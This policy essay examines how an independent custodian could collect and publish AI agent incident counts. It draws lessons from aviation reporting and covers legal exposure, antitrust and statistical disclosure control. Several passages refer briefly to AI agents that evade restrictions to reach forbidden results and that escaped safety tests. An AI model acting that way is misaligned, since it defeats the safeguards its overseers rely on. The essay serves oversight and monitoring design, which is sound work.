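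### Why pilots report to NASA

In October 1974 a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed TWA's fatal crash that December. United had shared the warning only within the company, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme the following year. But pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the FAA expected to get more information if NASA collected the reports.

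Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart and descends too early, without causing an accident. The pilot sends NASA a report, with the pilot's name and address on a detachable strip. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a crime, NASA passes it to the Justice Department and the FAA with the name attached. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes.

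If a pilot's report describes neither an accident nor a crime, NASA's analysts combine it with any others about the same event and may telephone the pilot for details. They then return the strip that identifies the pilot as a receipt, and keep no copy. They remove everything else that could identify the people involved, add the report to a public database if it merits full analysis, and destroy the original. If the report concerns a chart that looks dangerous, NASA alerts the organisation that can correct it, because NASA has no power to do so itself.

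The FAA promises not to seek these reports, and its regulations forbid it to use them in enforcement unless they concern crimes or accidents. It can still act on a violation it learns about from another source, though a pilot who reported promptly often avoids a penalty. The FAA says confidentiality has never been breached under NASA's management. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew sent 106,087 reports in 2023. Because reporting is voluntary, this total does not measure how often mistakes happen.

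AI developers could not get the same anonymity. A report from one of many thousands of pilots is hard to trace once the name is removed. There are only a few large AI developers, so a description of an agent's behaviour may be enough to identify its maker. Destroying the originals would also prevent a custodian from going back to them after an alert. NASA's system would suit individual engineers who want to report a problem at their company better than the companies' weekly counts.

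### How airlines pool flight data

The FAA and the industry began a second aviation programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), in 2007. Airlines contribute measurements from flight recorders and safety reports from their crews. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that runs a research centre for the FAA, holds the pooled data.

Each airline signs an agreement with MITRE giving analysts network access to its data, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. The airline first removes details that identify it or its crews. MITRE's analysts combine the data with public sources such as accident records. A board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve every analysis, and it sends the findings to joint safety teams that decide what to do. In return, each airline can compare its figures with an industry norm. ASIAS says that airlines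 continue to own their data, that other participants cannot see them directly, and that nobody may use them to punish anyone.

One study examined false or overcautious warnings that aircraft over Northern California were too close to the ground. Analysts later used the findings to help locate other parts of the country with frequent warnings. A crew might report a single false warning as a nuisance, but only the pooled data would show that such warnings were common at that location.

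Participation grew from 11 airlines in 2007 to 44 in 2013, and MITRE now counts 46, covering over 99% of US airline operations. After the programme's first decade, the NBAA, a trade association for business aviation, reported that it knew of no security breach or enforcement case arising from the data. It also reported that no airline had left over privacy or security. The association was encouraging its members to join, so it had reason to stress the successes.

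The rules that win the airlines' trust also keep the data from people who could use them. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013) found that FAA inspectors could not use the confidential data when overseeing airlines. Of 292 inspectors and analysts who knew the programme, 74% said seeing even national trends would improve their work. The FAA had promised to provide trends for drafting inspection guidance in 2010, but the date had slipped to December 2015.

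MITRE also had no power to make airlines fix gaps in their data, though it could detect them and ask for fixes. One airline captured only 60% to 75% of its monthly flight-recorder data because it had too few maintenance staff to download it. An AI developer could likewise leave a neglected monitor unfixed if the custodian relied on voluntary cooperation.

Collecting data also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB found that the FAA's air traffic organisation had multiple opportunities to identify the risk but analysed its data poorly, FedScoop reports. In its recommendations, the NTSB also criticised the FAA and the Army for not sharing data proactively. It was criticising the two agencies, not MITRE, but an AI custodian could fail for the same reasons.

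### Who could hold AI incident counts

No custodian does well on every criterion. The table assumes that each body receives counts and can ask for line lists after an alert.

| Custodian | Independence | Developers' trust | Power to compel | Security | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Independent of developers, but exposed to political pressure | Low, since it may also fine them | Strong if a law provides it | Varies by agency | Strong: legislators and records laws |
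| Security agency | Independent of developers, but part of the executive | Mixed | Weak without a new law | Strong | Weak: much of its work is secret |
| Industry body | Weak, since its members pay for it | High | Only what members agree to | Varies | Weak |
| Non-profit research centre | Good if developers don't fund it | Fairly high | None of its own | It would have to build this | Depends on its charter |
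| Developers keep records and answer queries | Weak, since they control the records | High | Depends on the contract or law | No central store to steal | Weak unless someone publishes the results |

A regulator can require reports from unwilling developers, but people do not freely admit mistakes to an agency that can punish them, which is why the FAA had NASA collect its reports. A security agency is used to keeping secrets, and the October federal guidance already directs incident reports towards NIST, the NSA and CISA. But it would be hard to establish a security agency's independence. The official designing the White House's reporting system works at the Pentagon, which is in dispute with Anthropic, and foreign developers might refuse to send anything to an American intelligence agency.

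The Frontier Model Forum could start counting incidents soonest, because its members already exchange information under an agreement. But it would be badly placed to accuse a member of leaving incidents out.

Leaving the records with developers has more advantages than the table shows. The custodian could send all five developers the same query, such as how many sessions last week involved an agent that met a restriction and got the forbidden result anyway. Each developer would run the query and return one number. Someone who broke into the custodian's systems would find no customer conversations or collection of working attacks. But a developer could change its records or run a different query, so the custodian would still need audits and planted incidents to detect this.

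The best arrangement is probably a non-profit research centre that holds the counts while developers keep the detailed records. A law would have to require the reports, because the centre could not compel them. Public money should pay for the centre, as the FAA pays for much of the aviation work, and the centre's board should include people from outside both the industry and the government. Inspectors should receive at least the trends, to avoid repeating the ASIAS programme's mistake. Developers would still worry about what happens when someone outside the arrangement asks for the data.

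### Who can force the data out

A contract between a developer and a custodian binds only the two of them. It can require the custodian to keep a count confidential, but it cannot override a public-records law or a court order.

Public-records requests mainly affect data held by government. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for its records, although the agency can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The act generally does not cover records held by a private non-profit, but it does cover copies that the non-profit sends to an agency. Legislatures can also exempt specific records, as California has done by excluding incident reports under SB 53 from its public-records law.

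Courts can also order private organizations to hand over data. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and subpoena them from outsiders. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. If a weekly count of agents working around restrictions existed, and the case got far enough for the parties to exchange evidence, the plaintiffs would surely ask for it.

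Enforcement agencies can demand company records without first filing a lawsuit. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Incident counts could matter in such a case if a company had advertised its agents as reliable while its own figures were getting worse.

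The European Commission has even more direct powers over AI companies. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research covers the tests from which the agents escaped. If they are right, the Commission might struggle to obtain incident data from tests, but not from products already on sale.

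No shared count exists, so none of these demands concerned one. But they show that a developer deciding in late 2026 whether to join a shared count would have to assume that regulators and plaintiffs on two continents might read the data it sent.

### Protecting the report but not the facts

Hoefer describes how the risk of legal action discourages candour. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants to prove. If lawyers expect the report to be used in court, they will advise the engineers to write less. Publication can also mislead, as when Amazon's scans of its training data made AI-generated abuse images seem far more common than the evidence showed.

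The case for access is that secrecy has hidden real dangers. While the FDA kept manufacturers' summaries to itself, surgeons could not look up how often staplers malfunctioned. Without the data, someone harmed by an AI agent may have no way to show that the developer knew about the fault. Hoefer points out that insurers, standards bodies and outside researchers also need evidence from real incidents to learn which precautions work. Outsiders cannot tell whether the custodian is doing its job unless they can see the data.

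Much of the conflict disappears if the law shields the custodian's copy from legal demands but not the developer's original records. The FAA cannot use a pilot's report to NASA in enforcement, but it can use radar recordings of the same flight. Similarly, a plaintiff could not subpoena developer B's weekly filing but could still demand B's logs of the session that caused the harm. Neither B nor the plaintiff would be worse off than if B had never filed. Only a statute could reliably provide this protection, because private parties can't create it by contract.

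The custodian can also limit what it could be forced to hand over by deleting line lists once it closes an investigation. A later subpoena would then produce only counts and a summary. The custodian would need a fixed deletion schedule, because destroying records once a lawsuit is likely can be illegal. The developers would still have to keep the underlying sessions, because the federal guidance asks them to preserve evidence after an incident.

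The public should still receive regular totals and an account of what the custodian did about each alert, even if individual filings stay confidential.

### When sharing among rivals breaks competition law

Competition law forbids agreements between rivals that restrict competition, and exchanging information can be part of such an agreement. If rivals see each other's current prices or output, each can avoid undercutting the others without anyone proposing a cartel. A count of incidents reveals little about prices or output, but the number of sessions is riskier to share because it measures output.

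In policy statements on health care from the 1990s, the Justice Department and the FTC described a "safety zone" for exchanges of price and cost information, within which they would not normally bring a case. For many years, lawyers in other industries also used its conditions as a rough guide to what American companies could safely share. The hypothetical developers would have failed two of those conditions.

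| Condition of the former safety zone | Developers A to E | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A third party manages the exchange | The custodian does | Yes |
| The data are more than three months old | The counts are about a week old | No |
| At least five contributors provide the data behind each statistic | There are exactly five | Yes |
| No contributor accounts for more than 25% of a statistic | A accounts for 40% and B for 30% | No |

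The zone also required that the statistics not reveal any one contributor's figures. Waiting three months would defeat the purpose of surveillance, since a warning about a malicious software package found in January could not go out until April. The 25% limit would be almost impossible to meet in an industry with a few very large companies.

The Justice Department withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed in July. In December 2024 both agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. No replacement safety zone appears to be in force as of December 2026. But an exchange of information was never illegal just because it fell outside the old zone, and withdrawing the zone did not change the underlying law. Under the Sherman Act, American courts usually weigh an exchange's harm to competition against its benefits. They consider how sensitive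 and recent the information is, whether it identifies particular companies, and how concentrated the market is.

Having a third party collect the data does not by itself remove the antitrust risk. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected detailed data from competing meat processors and sold them reports based on it. But the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems, partly because such information is technical and very different from prices. That description would fit a warning about a web page that hijacks agents, but not a weekly table of each developer's sessions.

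The European Union has no safety zone for information exchange either. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, the relevant factors include whether the information is commercially sensitive, how old it is and whether anyone can trace it to a company. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an exchange can break the law even without a wider cartel. The case concerned Portuguese banks that had exchanged planned loan terms and recent lending volumes.

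The five developers could avoid most of the antitrust risk by sending session counts only to the custodian. Rivals would receive only technical warnings and pooled rates, and the custodian's staff would not discuss prices or release dates with them. Each developer should also decide by itself how to respond to an alert. If all five agreed to suspend a popular feature, a regulator might see rivals jointly limiting what they sell, even if their motive was safety. A legal duty to report would also help, because companies that are each obeying a statute don't need an agreement with one another.

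If the scheme were voluntary, the developers could ask the Justice Department beforehand for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter would give cautious lawyers some reassurance now that the safety zone no longer exists, but it would not stop a customer from suing or bind the European Commission.

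## Publishing totals without revealing one developer's count

Pooling figures before sharing them with rivals protects a developer only if nobody can work out one company's count from the total. Hospitals face little risk of this. If 250 hospitals average 20 visits each for influenza-like illness, a hospital that subtracts its own 20 from the total of 5,000 learns only that the other 249 had 4,980 between them. The risk is greater with five developers. If they report 50 incidents in total and developer B subtracts its own 15, the remaining 35 belong to just four companies, and B knows that A is the biggest of them.

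### Rules for deciding whether a total is safe

Statistical agencies have the same problem with business surveys, because a region may have only two or three companies in an industry. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook on protecting such figures, describes three common rules. In the table, X is the total, and x₁ and x₂ are the largest and second-largest contributions.

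| Rule | The total is unsafe if | Example setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency | Fewer than n companies contribute | n = 3 |
| (n, k) dominance | The n largest contributions add up to more than k% of X | n = 2, k = 90 |
| p-percent | X − x₁ − x₂ is less than p% of x₁ | p = 10 |

The usual minimum is three contributors because, with two, each can subtract its own figure from the total and get the other's exactly. Three are still too few if one or two of them supply almost all of the total, and the other two rules cover that case. The p-percent rule focuses on the second-largest contributor because it can estimate the largest one's figure more closely than any other single company can.

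Suppose the custodian sets p at 10 and wants to publish both the usual weekly total for all incidents and the total for one category in which only A, B and E had incidents.

| | All incidents | One category |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | A 20, B 15, C 7.5, D 5, E 2.5 | A 20, B 15, E 1 |
| Total | 50 | 36 |
| Remainder without A and B | 15 | 1 |
| Remainder as a share of A's count | 75% | 5% |
| Highest A could be, as B sees it | 35 | 21 |
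| Safe to publish? | Yes | No |

B can subtract its own count of 15 from the category's total of 36 and learn that A's count is at most 21. The true figure is 20. The category would pass a dominance rule with n = 1 and k = 90, because A, the largest contributor, supplies only 56% of the total. It would fail with n = 2, because A and B together supply 97%.

sdcTools insists that agencies keep the values of k and p secret. If B knew that the custodian used p = 10, the mere appearance of a total would tell B that its estimate of A was at least 10% too high. B could then lower its limit for A in the first column from 35 to about 32.

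The p-percent rule in this form also assumes that companies don't share what they know. If B, C and D shared their counts, they could subtract their total of 27.5 from 50 and conclude that A's count is at most 22.5. If E shared its count too, they could calculate A's exactly. The counts could also be combined without collusion, since a financial adviser who works for several competitors may already know their figures. An insurer that covers four of the five developers could be in the same position.

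Rivals can also make a good guess without subtracting anything. If B knows from market research that A runs 40% of all agent sessions, it can estimate that A had 40% of the 50 incidents, or 20. The guess fails only when A's incident rate is unusually high or low. Rivals would most like to know whether it is, and the rules still keep them from finding out.

### Subtracting one table from another

Two totals can together reveal one developer's figure even if each is safe to publish alone. Suppose the custodian publishes a total of 50 for all five developers and, in another table, a total of 47.5 for developers that offer a shopping agent. Both pass the p-percent rule. But anyone who knows that E is the only developer without a shopping agent can subtract one total from the other to get E's figure, 2.5. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from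 surveys* (2026), guidance for British officials, gives the example of a table for ages 15 to 19 and another for ages 15 to 18, which together reveal the figures for 19-year-olds.

Tables from different months can overlap in the same way. If a sixth developer joins and the average weekly total rises from 50 to 58 with no other change, the newcomer must average about eight. Letting developers consent to publication has a similar effect. British law lets officials publish a figure that identifies a business if the business agrees in writing, and a custodian might offer developers the same choice. But if A, B, C and D all agreed, they would expose E's count even if E had not agreed.

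Withholding an unsafe figure doesn't always hide it either. If the custodian withholds the 36 but publishes the total for all categories and the figure for every other category, anyone can recover it by subtraction. Statistical agencies therefore withhold a second, otherwise safe figure, a practice called secondary suppression. In a table with only four or five broad categories, this removes a large share of the data.

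Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone who knows the rules for releasing totals could file carefully crafted reports and combine them with the published figures to learn about a competitor's incident. Suppose the custodian publishes a category only when it has at least ten reports, and A alone has filed three. If B files seven false ones, the custodian publishes a total of ten, and B can subtract its own seven to learn that its rivals had three such incidents. Audits would make this risky for an established developer, but less risky for a reporter that B had set up for the purpose.

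### Adding up counts that nobody else can see

All the rules above assume that the custodian has every developer's count. Secure aggregation lets developers add up their counts without showing them to anyone, including the custodian. Each developer splits its count into random pieces, called shares, and gives one to each participant. Sums return to zero at 1,000, so only their last three digits matter.

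Suppose A, B and C have 20, 15 and 8 incidents in a week. A picks 312 and 845 at random, then chooses 863 as its last share so that the three shares add up to 2,020, which counts as 20. B and C split their own counts the same way.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum of shares | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's incidents | 312 | 845 | 863 | 2,020 | 20 |
| B's incidents | 604 | 77 | 334 | 1,015 | 15 |
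| C's incidents | 950 | 421 | 637 | 2,008 | 8 |
| Column total, last three digits | 866 | 343 | 834 | 2,043 | 43 |

Each developer adds up the column of shares it holds and sends only the sum to the custodian. The custodian adds the three sums, 866, 343 and 834, to get 2,043, which counts as 43, the correct total. B has seen one of A's shares, 845, but 845 was equally likely whatever A's count was.

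But B learns the total, and can subtract its own 15 to find that A and C had 28 between them. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Troncoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) explains that such methods reveal nothing about the inputs except what someone can infer from the output. With only five contributors, the total can reveal a lot about individual counts.

Secure aggregation also can't show whether a count is true. *Reduce to the Max* (2011), which proposes a version for network data such as records of security incidents, assumes that participants may try to spy on each other but will not enter false figures. If B enters 5 instead of 15, the total falls from 43 to 33, and nobody else can tell that the missing ten were B's. A custodian who held the separate counts could at least ask B about the drop.

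The custodian also couldn't apply the p-percent rule without knowing the two largest counts, unless the developers ran that test inside the hidden calculation. And when the total rose, it wouldn't know whose records to ask for. Developers could reduce these problems by giving an auditor a sealed copy of each week's count, to open only after an alert or for a spot check.

### Pay gaps in Boston and cyberattacks at large companies

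Employers in Boston have used the technique on real salary data. The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure pay gaps across local employers, but at first no outside body would take the risk of holding the raw figures. *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, by Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, describes the system they built at Boston University so that no outside body had to. Each company adds a huge random number to each of its pay totals, then sends the disguised totals to the university and the random numbers to a separate organisation. That organisation adds up the random numbers across all companies, and the university subtracts their sum from the sum of the disguised totals to get the true combined figure. Neither can see a company's pay unless the two collude.

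In 2017 the system combined data on 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the Greater Boston workforce. White women earned 75 cents for every dollar white men earned, and the gap between men and women was larger than federal statistics had indicated. Massachusetts has since chosen Boston University to build a statewide version for a law requiring employers with 100 or more workers to submit wage data, according to the university's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps*.

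Lapets and colleagues say that recovering from incorrect data in such a system is often impossible. They did fix one problem in a related 2018 project with nine companies, when a company tried to enter a number above the software's limit of about 4.3 billion. They raised the limit partway through without seeing the figure, and learned only that it was too big for the old one. But if an AI developer double-counted five incidents, as developer A did in the earlier example, the error would probably stay in the total.

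Pooled data on cyberattacks are more like AI incident data, because companies are reporting their own failures. Companies fear that disclosure will hurt their image and teach competitors about their defences, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built a platform called SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) to let them pool encrypted figures. Decrypting the combined result requires every contributor to use its own key.

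SCRAM's first trial, in 2020, combined data on 50 security incidents at seven large companies, although a later paper from the project gives the number of companies as six. Three kinds of security failure had each cost the group more than $1 million. One involved attacks through unauthorised network connections, which every company said it had blocked. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues report that one firm in the trial had formatted its data wrongly.

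In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues used SCRAM again with 25 firms and found four incidents between January 2021 and June 2023, with total losses of $580,000. They also reported the number of losses in each of several size bands. Two firms had lost between $50,000 and $500,000, and a third between $5,000 and $50,000. To build a risk model, they assumed that the two smaller losses were each near $50,000, subtracted them from the total, and estimated the largest at about $450,000.

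Their figure depends on that assumption, and they weren't trying to expose anyone. But even without the assumption, the two firms in the upper band lost at least $530,000 between them, so the worst-hit firm must have lost at least $265,000. The encryption worked, but the published totals still narrowed one firm's loss to within a factor of two. Anyone who knew which firm had suffered a big attack could have matched the loss to that firm.

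*Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty's 2024 MIT thesis, showed more systematically that the platform's outputs reveal sensitive information about individual participants. The thesis also found existing privacy methods inadequate for such small groups and proposed two new ones. In one, participants turn their numbers into yes-or-no questions and answer some at random. In the other, the system groups similar values and publishes only a summary of each group.

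### Adding random noise

In differential privacy, one of the methods that Magrefty tested, the custodian protects against subtraction by adding a small amount of random noise to the total, so that nobody can tell from the published figure whether a particular event or company was in the data. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1, adding or removing the protected event or company changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. A smaller ε gives more protection but needs more noise.

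For the most common kind of noise, the standard deviation is:

standard deviation of the noise = √2 × (the most the protected item can change the total) ÷ ε

A single incident can change the total by 1, so hiding it at ε = 1 takes noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. If a developer can have up to 40 incidents in a week, hiding whether that developer took part takes noise with a standard deviation of about 57, which is more than the usual total of 50.

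| What the noise hides | Standard deviation of the noise | Standard deviation of the published total, including chance | Rise needed for an alert at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 7.1 | 21 |
| One incident | 1.4 | 7.2 | 22 |
| One developer with up to 40 incidents | 57 | 57 | 171 |

The smaller noise barely changes the totals and would protect a customer who doesn't want anyone to learn that its agent misbehaved on a certain day. It does little to hide a developer's count, since B's estimate for A in the unsafe category would still be 21, give or take one or two.

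The larger noise would hide A's count, but incidents would have to more than quadruple, from 50 to 221, before the published total raised an alert. The custodian would also have to record any count above 40 as 40, so part of a surge at A could be lost before the noise was added. For the 250 hospitals, the same noise would be about 1% of the total of 5,000, which is less than the total's ordinary chance variation.

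Repeated publication weakens the protection further. If the counts stay roughly steady, a rival can average 52 weekly totals and cut the noise from 57 to about eight. Noise affects narrow categories most because it hides rare combinations, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out. A category that averages one incident a week would be hard to track even with noise of 1.4.

### What delay and coarser tables cost

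A custodian that doesn't want to add noise can publish later or in less detail. The Government Analysis Function notes that recent business data may be especially valuable to competitors, so old figures are safer to release, but a long delay prevents early warning. Publishing monthly totals instead of weekly ones is a milder step that helps mainly with rare categories, where C and D may have no incidents in one week but a few over four. If every developer's count is four times as large, the shares stay the same, and so does the result of the p-percent rule.

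Merging categories is more effective. Suppose the custodian combines the unsafe category with another in which A to E recorded 2, 2, 7, 4 and 3 incidents. The merged counts are 22, 17, 7, 4 and 4, for a total of 54. Subtracting A's and B's counts leaves 15, which is 68% of A's count, so the total is now safe to publish. But if incidents in the second category double from 18 to 36, the increase is 4.2 standard deviations in that category alone and only 2.4 in the merged one. With a threshold of three standard deviations, someone monitoring the public table would probably miss the increase.

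Publishing totals for wider regions has the same drawback. A total for Europe would protect a developer whose product is popular only in Poland, but it could also hide a misuse technique spreading in Polish.

### Two tiers or published names

The custodian can avoid much of this trade-off with a two-tier design. It receives each developer's full counts every week and runs its early-warning alarms on those. The public receives broad quarterly totals that pass the p-percent rule and only need to show the general trend. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends work on such tiered sharing, including ways to act on urgent alerts without directly disclosing proprietary model details.

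Developers would see more than the public but less than the custodian. If the custodian privately sends developer B a comparison with the pooled rate, B can multiply that rate by an estimate of total sessions and subtract its own count to estimate the other developers' combined count. The custodian should therefore apply the p-percent rule to anything it sends to developers, even if the public never sees it.

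Trout and colleagues are more optimistic about the technical side, calling anonymising and aggregating AI incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". They have in mind reports from companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it. That is plausible with thousands of deployers, because each would contribute a small share of the total, like one hospital among hundreds. It is much less plausible with only five developers, because better encryption can't reduce developer A's share of the total. Collecting some counts from deployers would therefore help with both confidentiality and detection.

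The alternative is to publish each developer's figures by name. Customers could avoid the riskiest products, researchers could compare the counts with public evidence, and companies would have a reason to improve. There would also be no need to stop people from working out a developer's count by subtraction. Car buyers already have something similar. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) shows a table of American insurance losses by make and model as an example of how a society manages a complex risk.

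However, those figures come from insurers, so a car maker can't lower them by looking less carefully for crashes. Publishing developers' names would reward weak monitoring, because each developer counts its own incidents. Weitzner also cites an earlier finding about critical infrastructure that companies will not take part candidly without assurances of confidentiality, though the public should know the general state of security. sdcTools similarly warns that companies expecting a table to expose them may refuse to answer a business survey or, if the survey is compulsory, send incorrect figures.

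The two-tier design is therefore the better starting point for counts that developers produce themselves. Its weakness is that outsiders have to trust the custodian, as surgeons had to trust the FDA's public database. The custodian could publish some figures by developer name from the start without discouraging developers from looking for incidents, such as whether each developer filed on time, what share of its sessions it monitors, and how many planted incidents it caught. After measuring detection rates for a year or two, the custodian could use them to correct the incident rates and publish those by name too, starting with the most severe categories.
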